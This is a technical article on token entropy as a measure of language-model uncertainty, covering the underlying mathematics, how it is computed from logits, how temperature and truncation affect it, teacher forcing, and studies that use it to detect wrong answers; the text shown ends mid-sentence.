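# Token entropy as a measure of language-model uncertainty

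## Token probabilities, entropy and instruction tuning

Token entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of a text. It is low when one continuation takes nearly all of the probability and high when many continuations share it. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities. Researchers and engineers therefore use it as a sign of how unsure a model is, both to flag answers that may be wrong and to look for prompts designed to mislead the model. Whether it suits either purpose depends on what the probabilities describe and how training has shaped them.

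### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to any fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

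$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The full set of probabilities at one position is the next-token distribution.

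Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate such a distribution for the token after "So long and thanks for", giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution or takes the most probable one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each distribution depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model generated. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most probable token might be "Charles", and "Darwin" becomes the most probable only after "Charles" has been added. A model can also run on an existing text, predicting a distribution at every position without choosing any tokens (teacher forcing).

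### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows as the probability shrinks. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the probability of the text is the product of their probabilities. Surprisal is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is to base 2, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

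Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the surprisal to expect before the next token is known. It weights the surprisal of each possible token by that token's probability and adds up the results:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Each face of a fair coin has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, so the entropy is also 0.693 nats. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and tails 2.303, but tails is rare, so the entropy, which weights each surprisal by its probability, is 0.325 nats. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For *n* possible outcomes, its maximum is ln *n*, which it reaches when all are equally likely. The four candidate next words after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.21 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

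The entropy formula uses only the probabilities, so it doesn't account for what the tokens mean or which of them is correct. If one model gives 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to a wrong one, and another model does the reverse, both distributions have an entropy of 0.325 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. If a model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average surprisal is 1.386 nats and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity differs from entropy, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Calculating perplexity requires the tokens that actually occurred, while entropy can be calculated from the model's distributions alone. For example, if a coin that almost always lands heads lands tails, the throw has low entropy but high surprisal.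 Token entropy can be averaged over a stated set of positions (mean entropy) or measured at the final position alone (last-token entropy).

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the surprisal of the actual next token, so a model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in such text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training data. An instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further after pretraining, replies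 that the capital is Paris.

Lambert also gives an example with real output. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then goes on to internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented instruction-tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

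The first stage, instruction fine-tuning, continues the training on example requests with suitable replies, using the same penalty as pretraining. Preference tuning then works on whole replies. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of replies, commonly train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more probable. Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for the first stage, about a million preference pairs for the second and roughly ten thousand prompts for the last. The leading models of 2026 go through many more rounds, though their makers have not published full details.

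During instruction fine-tuning, developers usually exclude prompt tokens from the loss so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users type. The training therefore acts directly on the distributions at answer positions and changes those within the prompt only as a side effect. Reinforcement learning also changes what a probability means. In a base model, a probability of 0.9 for a token is an estimate of how often that token follows similar text. In an instruction-tuned model, it also reflects in part which replies the training rewarded, and rewarding good replies does not by itself require the probability to match any real frequency.

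### How a chat reaches the model

A conversation also reaches the network as one sequence of tokens. The chat template combines the separate messages into that sequence. It normally starts with the system text, which holds the operator's instructions, then alternates between the user's messages and the model's answers. Special tokens separate the messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural role and no linguistic content.

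Chat models can use different templates even when they were trained from the same base model. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B that use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end a prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

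When the opening marker is in place, the distribution at the last position of the prompt is the model's prediction for the first token of the answer. If the marker is missing, the model may instead be predicting the rest of the user's message, in which case the entropy doesn't measure uncertainty about the answer.

### What "uncertainty" can mean

Token entropy measures uncertainty in its plainest sense, which is how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. This spread can be wide even when the answer is not in doubt. For example, a reply about the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "The" or "It", all leading to the same answer. If a model instead opens nearly every such reply with "The capital of", the entropy at the first token is close to zero, even when the answer is very uncertain and the model goes on to name the wrong capital.

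Uncertainty about which answer is right depends instead on how probability is spread over answers, regardless of wording. One way to approximate this is to sample several replies, group those that share a meaning and compute the entropy over the groups (semantic entropy). Another is to restrict the wording in advance. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to separate uncertainty about facts from the many ways a sentence can continue.

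Token entropy is also distinct from lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model predicting a fair coin flip. The model is completely uncertain, but it isn't missing any fact it could learn, because no additional context or training data would allow a better forecast than 50 per cent. The opposite case is more dangerous in practice. A model can put 95 per cent of its probability on a wrong answer, and the distribution does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

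The literature distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns, because the outcome is random or several continuations are acceptable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better training data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little written material. Both kinds can flatten a next-token distribution. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), the output tends to become more uniform when a model has not learned the answer, but a model that has learned it may still spread its probability over several correct phrasings.

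The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the result of a toss better than chance, and uncertainty about the seemingly random toss would then count as epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also treat the distinction as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

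Given such a convention, the standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses several models, or several versions of one. It subtracts the average entropy of the models' individual predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction, and counts the difference as epistemic. Suppose two models predict a coin flip. If both give heads a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the difference is zero and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives heads 0.9 and the other gives tails 0.9, the averaged prediction is still 50:50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.325. The difference of 0.368 nats comes from disagreement between the models. This method can still fail, because the difference stays small when the models disagree but each makes a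 vague prediction.

A single model that runs once over a text gives only one distribution per position, so there is no disagreement between distributions to measure. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore hold that per-token entropy cannot by itself separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Work on language models often ignores the distinction, according to *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which itself assumes well-curated question sets and treats the remaining ambiguity as negligible. This shortcut is reasonable for quiz questions with one correct answer but poor for a request to write a poem.

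### Scoring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well entropy separates wrong answers from correct ones. With wrong answers as the positive class, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one.

The AUROC of entropy as a predictor of wrong answers is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with a tie counted as half. For example, if two wrong answers have entropies of 1.2 and 0.4 nats and three right answers have 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.4 and 0.9, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. A value well below 0.5 means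 that the score tends to rank right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy in the example would not change it. It does not provide a threshold for raising an alarm or reflect how common positive cases are. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many more false alarms than true ones.

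### Manipulated inputs

An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a model act against its training or its operator's instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it instead of its operator's or user's instructions. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

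None of these definitions involves probability, and an attack may not produce a detectable change in the next-token distribution. A jailbreak might present the model with unfamiliar input and flatten its predictions, or it might make the forbidden reply overwhelmingly likely. The questions are therefore when spread over next tokens indicates doubt about the answer or a lack of knowledge, and whether it reveals manipulation.

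## Computing mean and last-token entropy from logits

A single forward pass over a text gives a next-token distribution at each position, and token entropy is the entropy of that distribution. Results for the same model and text can differ depending on the positions counted, the temperature and how much of the vocabulary is included.

### One entropy for each position

A forward pass over a text of *T* tokens returns *T* rows of logits, each with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The network computes row *t* from tokens 1 to *t*, and that row predicts token *t* + 1. In a ten-token text, row 4 predicts the fifth token, row 10 predicts the token that would follow the text, and no row predicts the first token.

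It is easy to select logit rows that are off by one. Counting from 1, the right rows for a 20-token answer that follows a 100-token prompt are 100 to 119. Rows 101 to 120 would leave out the prediction of the first answer token and add a prediction of whatever comes after the answer. This error is usually easy to notice when computing surprisal, because pairing each row with the wrong token gives implausibly low probabilities. Entropy doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so the wrong values look plausible.

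The next step is log-softmax, which gives the logarithm of each probability directly. If *Z* is the sum of *e* raised to each logit, then

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln Z$$

Putting this into the entropy formula, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$H = -\sum_i p_i (z_i - \ln Z) = \ln Z - \sum_i p_i z_i$$

Entropy is therefore log *Z* minus the expected logit, which is the average of the logits weighted by their probabilities.

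If a vocabulary has four tokens with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, raising *e* to each logit gives 54.598, 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Their sum, *Z*, is 65.705, so log *Z* is 4.185. The probabilities are 0.8310, 0.1125, 0.0414 and 0.0152, and the expected logit is 3.590. The entropy is 4.185 − 3.590 = 0.595 nats, or 0.859 bits. The maximum for four tokens is 1.386 nats.

Adding 10 to every logit raises log *Z* to 14.185 and the expected logit to 13.590, so the entropy is still 0.595. Software relies on this when it subtracts the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating. The subtraction prevents overflow, since *e* to the power of 89 is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

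Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, argue that this invariance discards useful information, because large logits indicate more evidence behind a prediction and softmax removes this signal. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they take the *K* largest logits at a position, set any negative ones to zero, add 1 to each and divide *K* by the total. With all four logits from the example, the result is 4/11, or 0.36. Adding 10 to each logit lowers it to 4/51, or 0.08, without changing the next-token distribution.

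The problem with this argument is that the pretraining penalty depends on the logits only through softmax, so it does not reward any particular overall level of the logits. Whether that level carries information has to be tested. Cui and colleagues report that their method improves average AUROC by 18.2 per cent over the strongest competing methods for closed models, but it also trains a small model to imitate the closed one, so that figure alone does not show how much the logit level contributes.

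### Padding and masks

In the style of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, the calculation looks like this:

```python
logits = model(tokens).logits.float()    # texts × positions × vocabulary
logp = logits.log_softmax(-1)
H = -(logp.exp() * logp).sum(-1)         # one entropy per position
mean = (H * mask).sum(1) / mask.sum(1)   # one mean per text
```

The mask holds a 1 for each position to count and a 0 for every other position. Programs usually process several texts together and add padding tokens to the shorter ones to make the lengths equal. The model also returns logits at the padding positions, but they are meaningless. Suppose a text has 10 real positions with an average entropy of 0.6 nats, followed by 30 padding positions that average 2.0. Without a mask, the mean is 1.65. The mask must apply to the count as well as the sum, because dividing the masked sum by 40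 instead of 10 would give 0.15. For last-token entropy, the program must pick the last real position in each text, which may not be the last position in the padded sequence.

The same mask can restrict the mean to prompt tokens or to generated tokens. The result also depends on whether a study averages within each text first. If a 10-token text has a mean entropy of 1.0 and a 90-token text has a mean of 0.2, the average of the two means is 0.6, but pooling all 100 positions gives 0.28.

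Some software bans a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. The code above then multiplies zero by minus infinity, which gives an undefined result, but the token should contribute zero to the entropy. Storing all the logits can also use too much memory. Eight texts of 4,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 produce about 4.1 billion logits, or 16 gigabytes at 32 bits each, so programs often process the positions in blocks and keep only the entropies.

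### Temperature

When a model generates text, the software often divides every logit by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates the probability. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and spreads it out. The four logits from the earlier example give:

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probability of top token | Entropy (nats) |
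|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 0 | 0.979 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.831 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.579 | 1.110 |

The entropy approaches zero as the temperature does, and approaches 1.386 at very high temperatures.

Changing the temperature can reverse which of two positions has the higher entropy. If the first position has two equally likely tokens and no other possibilities, its entropy is 0.693 nats at any temperature. If the second has a top token with a logit of 0 and a thousand others with logits of −9, its entropy is 1.105 nats at temperature 1 but only 0.0003 at temperature 0.5, because halving the temperature reduces the total probability of the thousand unlikely tokens to nearly zero. A detector that ranks texts by entropy may therefore have a different AUROC at each temperature.

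It is safest to compute entropy from the raw logits at temperature 1, whatever temperature produced the text. This matters most under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as temperature approaches zero, so entropy computed after temperature scaling would be zero everywhere. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens cause a similar problem if the software records the probabilities after discarding them.

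Temperature also changes which tokens the model generates, and therefore every later distribution. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) had Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, answer 500 MATH benchmark problems at sampling temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, with three runs at each temperature. Mean entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.657 to 0.702 at the lowest temperature and 0.724 to 0.748 at the highest. The AUROC for summed entropy varied less with temperature; it was 0.787 to 0.816 at the lowest and 0.812 to 0.815 at the highest. Because the answers differed between temperatures, the experiment measures temperature's combined effect on the text and on its entropy.

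### From many positions to one number

Cui and colleagues credit mean token entropy to a study of machine translation. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to predict how good a translation was without a reference translation and without training a separate model on human ratings. They expected a translation to be better when the system concentrated its probability on a few words. At each step they computed the entropy over the whole target vocabulary, then took the average over the sentence:

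$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the translation and $H_t$ is the entropy of the distribution from which the system chose token *t*.

An average can hide one uncertain choice in a long text. Suppose a model faces an even choice between two tokens at one position and is certain at all the others. The common ways of summarising the text give:

| Summary | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
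|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.139 | 0.014 |
| Maximum | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sum | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Last value, if the choice comes earlier | 0 | 0 |

A long sentence with one doubtful date could follow this pattern. The model may give two years similar probabilities, but the surrounding words are predictable, and their low entropy brings the mean towards zero.

The maximum avoids this dilution, but a harmless choice between "The" and "It" raises it just as much. The sum also avoids the dilution, but it tends to grow with length because the other tokens in real text usually have small entropies that add up.

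Fomicheva and colleagues found that averaging the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens can hide differences in translation quality. In their data, two translations from Estonian had almost the same averages, −0.50 and −0.48, but their human ratings were 62 and 1 out of 100. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones. The researchers therefore also measured the standard deviation of the log-probabilities within each sentence.

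Averaging entropy over a short window is a compromise between using one token and using the whole text. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used entropy to look for points where a model's long chains of reasoning about text and images could branch. Single-token entropy was noisy because punctuation and function words often had high values. Averages over windows of 4 to 8 tokens identified the branching points best, and windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal. In the two-way example above, the mean over a window containing the uncertain choice is 0.173 nats for 4 tokens and 0.022 nats for 32.

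Memoli Buffa and Del Corro describe each response with 17 numbers, including the mean, maximum, sum, standard deviation and several percentiles of its token entropies. They train a small classifier to combine these numbers, but the classifier needs examples with known quality scores.

Last-token entropy involves no averaging. It is easiest to interpret when the whole answer fits into one token and the final position predicts that token. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) tell models to answer in a single token. Their questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options. If all the probability falls on ten option labels, the entropy is at most 2.303 nats.

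They used the result to choose training examples for small models, favouring questions on which the small model had higher entropy than much larger models. Across three small models, accuracy after training averaged 57.15 per cent with this selection and 55.08 per cent with random selection, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±1 point. Entropy at one position helped somewhat in choosing examples, but more of the gain over ordinary training came from adding single-token answers to the training data.

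### Entropy and surprisal

Entropy is the expected surprisal. In the four-token example, each surprisal is log *Z* minus the logit, which gives 0.185, 2.185, 3.185 and 4.185 nats. Over many samples from this distribution, the average surprisal approaches the entropy of 0.595 nats. A single sample has a surprisal of 0.185 nats if it is the top token and at least 2.185 nats otherwise, so its surprisal never equals the entropy.

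Under greedy decoding, the surprisal of the chosen token can never exceed the entropy:

$$-\ln p_{\max} \leq H$$

The most probable token has the lowest surprisal, and entropy is the probability-weighted average surprisal over all tokens, so entropy is never lower than the surprisal of the most probable token. The two are equal only when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each position, so the average surprisal of a greedily generated answer never exceeds its mean entropy.

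The entropy of a distribution and the surprisal of the token chosen from it can differ greatly. Suppose the model chooses the top token, which has a probability of 0.5 and so a surprisal of 0.693 nats. If one other token has the remaining half, the entropy is also 0.693 nats. If a thousand tokens share the remaining half equally, the entropy rises to 4.147 nats, but the surprisal is still 0.693 nats.

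Neither entropy nor surprisal is always the better predictor, because entropy doesn't depend on which token the model chose and surprisal doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread. Fomicheva and colleagues compared both with ratings by professional translators, using 1,000 test sentences for each of six language pairs. The figures below are correlations with those ratings. The sign of the entropy is reversed so that higher is better in both columns.

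| Translation | Average log-probability | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 0.399 | 0.457 |
| Nepali to English | 0.482 | 0.528 |
| Estonian to English | 0.486 | 0.421 |
| Romanian to English | 0.647 | 0.613 |
| English to German | 0.208 | 0.147 |
| English to Chinese | 0.257 | 0.251 |

Average log-probability is the negative of average surprisal. Entropy did better for the two language pairs with the least training data, and log-probability did better for the other four, though only barely for Chinese.

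Mean entropy and average surprisal can differ much more in current language models. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on MATH, mean entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.774, while average surprisal had an AUROC of 0.413, which is below chance. For Phi-3.5-Mini, the figures were close, at 0.728 and 0.698 respectively. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, which does not change the order of the scores, so the two had the same AUROC in every test.

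Inconsistent names make studies harder to compare. Some papers use "predictive entropy" for the average surprisal of a generated answer, which is not comparable with mean Shannon entropy. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), helps explain this usage. It estimates the entropy over all complete outputs, which are far too numerous for an exact calculation, by sampling outputs and averaging either their surprisals or the token entropies along them, in both cases divided by length. Averaging surprisal over many samples gives a sound estimate of entropy, but the surprisal of one output is not itself an entropy.

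Malinin and Gales also worked with an ensemble of several models. *MARS* (2024) explains that Kuhn and colleagues later reduced the ensemble to a single model because language models had become so large. This made the calculation practical but left no disagreement between models to measure. Fomicheva and colleagues took an intermediate approach, running one translation model 30 times on each sentence with different parts of the network switched off at random. In all six language pairs, the average log-probability over these runs correlated better with human ratings than the log-probability from one ordinary run. For Estonian, the correlation rose from 0.486 to 0.642. The method requires 30 forward passes instead of one.

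Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, avoid the confusion over names by listing entropy and negative log-probability as separate measures. They record the maximum, minimum, sum and average over a response for both of these and for two other measures based on probabilities and logits.

### Entropy from the top *k* probabilities

The calculations so far use the whole vocabulary, but many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the *k* most probable tokens at each step. Two common ways to compute entropy from these probabilities are to apply the formula to them directly, or to renormalise them first, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1.

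Keeping only the top two tokens from the four-token example leaves probabilities of 0.8310 and 0.1125, which sum to 0.9434. Without renormalising, the entropy is 0.400 nats. Renormalising changes the probabilities to 0.881 and 0.119 and gives 0.365 nats. Both values are below the full entropy of 0.595 nats, and neither method can give a value above it. A third method treats everything outside the top *k* as one extra token, which gives 0.562 nats here.

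These methods break down when the distribution is very flat. The second column below takes an extreme case in which 100,000 tokens are equally likely:

| Method | Four-token example, *k* = 2 | 100,000 equal tokens, *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.595 | 11.513 |
| Top *k*, not renormalised | 0.400 | 0.002 |
| Top *k*, renormalised | 0.365 | 2.996 |
| Top *k* plus one extra token | 0.562 | 0.003 |

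If entropy is computed from only the top 20 tokens without renormalising, a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens has an entropy near zero, because those 20 tokens hold only 0.02 per cent of the probability. Renormalising gives ln 20, or 2.996 nats, which is the highest value possible with 20 tokens. When the total probability of the top *k* tokens is close to 1, both truncated figures are usually close to the full entropy. Even then, a small remainder can matter if it is spread over many tokens. For example, one per cent of the probability, shared equally by 100,000 tokens, adds 0.161 nats.

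Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compute entropy from the top 20 tokens without renormalising. To check the effect, they recalculated the entropies for Phi-3.5-Mini over its full vocabulary on three benchmarks of mathematics and physics questions. The AUROC changed by at most 0.002 for mean entropy and 0.007 for maximum entropy, so truncation did little harm to the ranking of answers in this test. However, the test covered only one model, and on such questions a few continuations may account for nearly all the probability at most steps. It doesn't show that truncation is safe for unusual inputs that flatten the distribution, where the formula without renormalisation is least accurate.

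Some studies divide entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to get a score between 0 and 1. In the four-token example, this gives 0.595/1.386, or 0.429. Within one model, the division changes only the scale, so it has no effect on AUROC. It can mislead when comparing models with different vocabulary sizes, because an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats in any vocabulary, but a normalized score of 0.067 with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.059 with one of 128,000. The division also does not correct for models splitting the same text into different numbers of tokens.

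### Access to log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the full logits, but users of closed models depend on what the vendor's interface returns. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) say that commercial interfaces expose log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per step, and that most services that run models provide them. Their own experiments used nine open models that they ran themselves, and did not test a closed service. A particular closed model may return fewer than 20 log-probabilities or none, because vendors decide which models return them and can change the terms. Anyone planning to use entropy with a closed model in late 2026 needs to check its current documentation.

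The measures one can compute depend on what the model's interface returns. Log-probabilities are enough for entropy and surprisal, but they omit the overall level of the logits, which the evidence measure of Cui and colleagues requires. If the interface returns values only for generated tokens, one cannot calculate prompt-token entropy. If it returns only text, one can run that text through an open model, as Cui and colleagues do with the small model they train to imitate the closed one. The entropies then describe the open model's predictions, and how well they reflect the closed model depends on how closely the two distributions match.

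## Teacher forcing and the model's own text

Token entropy depends on the preceding text (the prefix). During generation, the prefix includes the model's own earlier tokens. When a program runs the model over an existing text, the prefix may come from a benchmark, a user or a book. The calculation is the same in each case, but the result measures something different.

### Teacher forcing in training

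Teacher forcing began as a way to train recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Ronald Williams and David Zipser named it in 1989, when it was already in frequent use. At each step the network predicts the next item, and the training program then feeds in the real item, even if the prediction was wrong. Suppose the training text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network predicts "river" after "The". With teacher forcing, the next input is still "capital". Without it, the next input would be "river", and the program would penalise the network for not continuing "The river" with "of France is Paris".

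Language models are still trained with teacher forcing. Because the whole text is available in advance, a transformer (the network design behind most current models) can predict the tokens at all positions at once, while a mask hides later tokens from each position.

The drawback is that the model trains only on real prefixes but has to continue its own text when it generates. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) tries to reduce this mismatch. The method first runs the model on the real text to get its predictions. It then replaces the input for each answer token with a blend of the real token and the model's prediction, and trains on the result. A random number α sets the prediction's share of the blend. If α is 0.5 and the model gave the real token a probability of 0.6, the real token has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2. If α is 0, the method is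 the same as ordinary teacher forcing. In the paper's experiments, drawing α at random worked better than fixing it.

### Scoring a text in one pass

The same procedure can score a text without updating the model's weights. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual way to score a chosen answer, which is to join it to the question, run the model once and read the predictions at the answer positions. Scoring 500 existing tokens takes one forward pass, whereas generating 500 tokens takes 500 sequential steps.

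Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the supplied tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. Suppose the reference answer to the question about *The Origin of Species* is "Charles Darwin", but the model nearly always begins such answers with "The book was written by". At the second answer position, the prefix ends in "Charles", so "Darwin" has a probability close to 1. The entropy there is close to zero, even though the model would rarely begin its own answer with "Charles".

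If someone saved a model's output but not the logits, replaying the text through the model can recover the entropies from generation. Scoring a reference answer instead gives the entropies along an answer that a person chose. These don't measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote its own answer, which may have differed from the reference.

Researchers also score text unrelated to the model's answers. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) computes entropies over a corpus of English stories to predict how people read them. Readers anticipate whole words, but a word may consist of several tokens, so the entropy of its first token leaves out any uncertainty about the rest. Estimates from sampling whole words were consistently higher than first-token entropy, and the relative difference was larger for nouns and adjectives than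 for prepositions. The model did not write the user's prompt either, so entropy at prompt positions measures how predictable the user's wording is.

### When a replay matches the original

A replay recovers the original entropies only if the tokens, the template and the temperature all match.

Software usually returns a model's answer as a string, so a program that replays the answer has to split it into tokens again. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that this may produce different tokens from the ones the model generated, even though the text is the same. For example, a model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer turns the finished word into a single token. The replay would then have one position where the original had two. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* calls this problem retokenization drift. To help users avoid it, vLLM, a widely used program for running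 models, can now return the exact token IDs. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists retokenization first among three causes of mismatched log-probabilities when a conversation passes through a standard web interface.

The template matters because every prediction depends on the whole prefix. If the original request included a system prompt and the replay leaves it out, the entropy at every answer token can change, even if the tokens themselves are identical.

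Temperature has to match because some studies record entropy after temperature scaling, as Chen and colleagues do for reasoning models. With top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, the reported probabilities may also differ from those the sampler used (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Differences can remain even when everything matches. Developers who train models by reinforcement learning often generate text with one program and recompute its probabilities with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to numerical precision, the order in which the programs add numbers and the low-level code that does the arithmetic. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*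 (2026) found that the average difference in token probability was small but the largest could reach 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. These papers compare the probabilities of chosen tokens, not entropies, but replay probably recovers mean entropy over many positions more reliably than entropy at one position.

### The entropy of a whole output

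Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over all complete outputs that a model could give to a prompt. If *Y* is the output,

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln p(y)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over outputs drawn from the model itself. The chain rule splits this quantity into steps:

$$H(Y) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p}\left[H(Y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the text before token *t*, and $H(Y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the token entropy after that prefix. Each step contributes its token entropy averaged over prefixes, with each prefix weighted by how often the model would produce it.

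For example, suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A the next token is certain, and after B four tokens are equally likely. The first step has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The second step has an entropy of 0 after A and ln 4 = 1.386 nats after B, so its expected entropy is 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139 nats. The sequence entropy is 0.325 + 0.139 = 0.464 nats.

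Listing the complete outputs gives the same result. One output has probability 0.9 and four have probability 0.025 each, so the entropy is 0.464 nats. For real models, researchers estimate sequence entropy from samples.

### The unbiasedness theorem

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, compare two estimates that need only one sampled output. One is the surprisal of the whole output. The other is the sum of its token entropies:

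$$\hat{H}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(Y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

By the definition of entropy, the surprisal of an output sampled from the model is an unbiased estimate of the sequence entropy. By the theorem, the sum of the output's token entropies is also unbiased, as long as the sequence entropy is finite.

The proof writes the surprisal of an output as the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Because outputs differ in length, the term for step *t* is zero if the output has already ended. No term is negative, so the average of this infinite sum equals the sum of the terms' averages. The proof then holds the prefix fixed and averages over the next token. The model draws that token from its own next-token distribution, so the average surprisal is the token entropy. Replacing each surprisal with the token entropy therefore leaves the overall average unchanged.

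In the two-step example, the estimates are:

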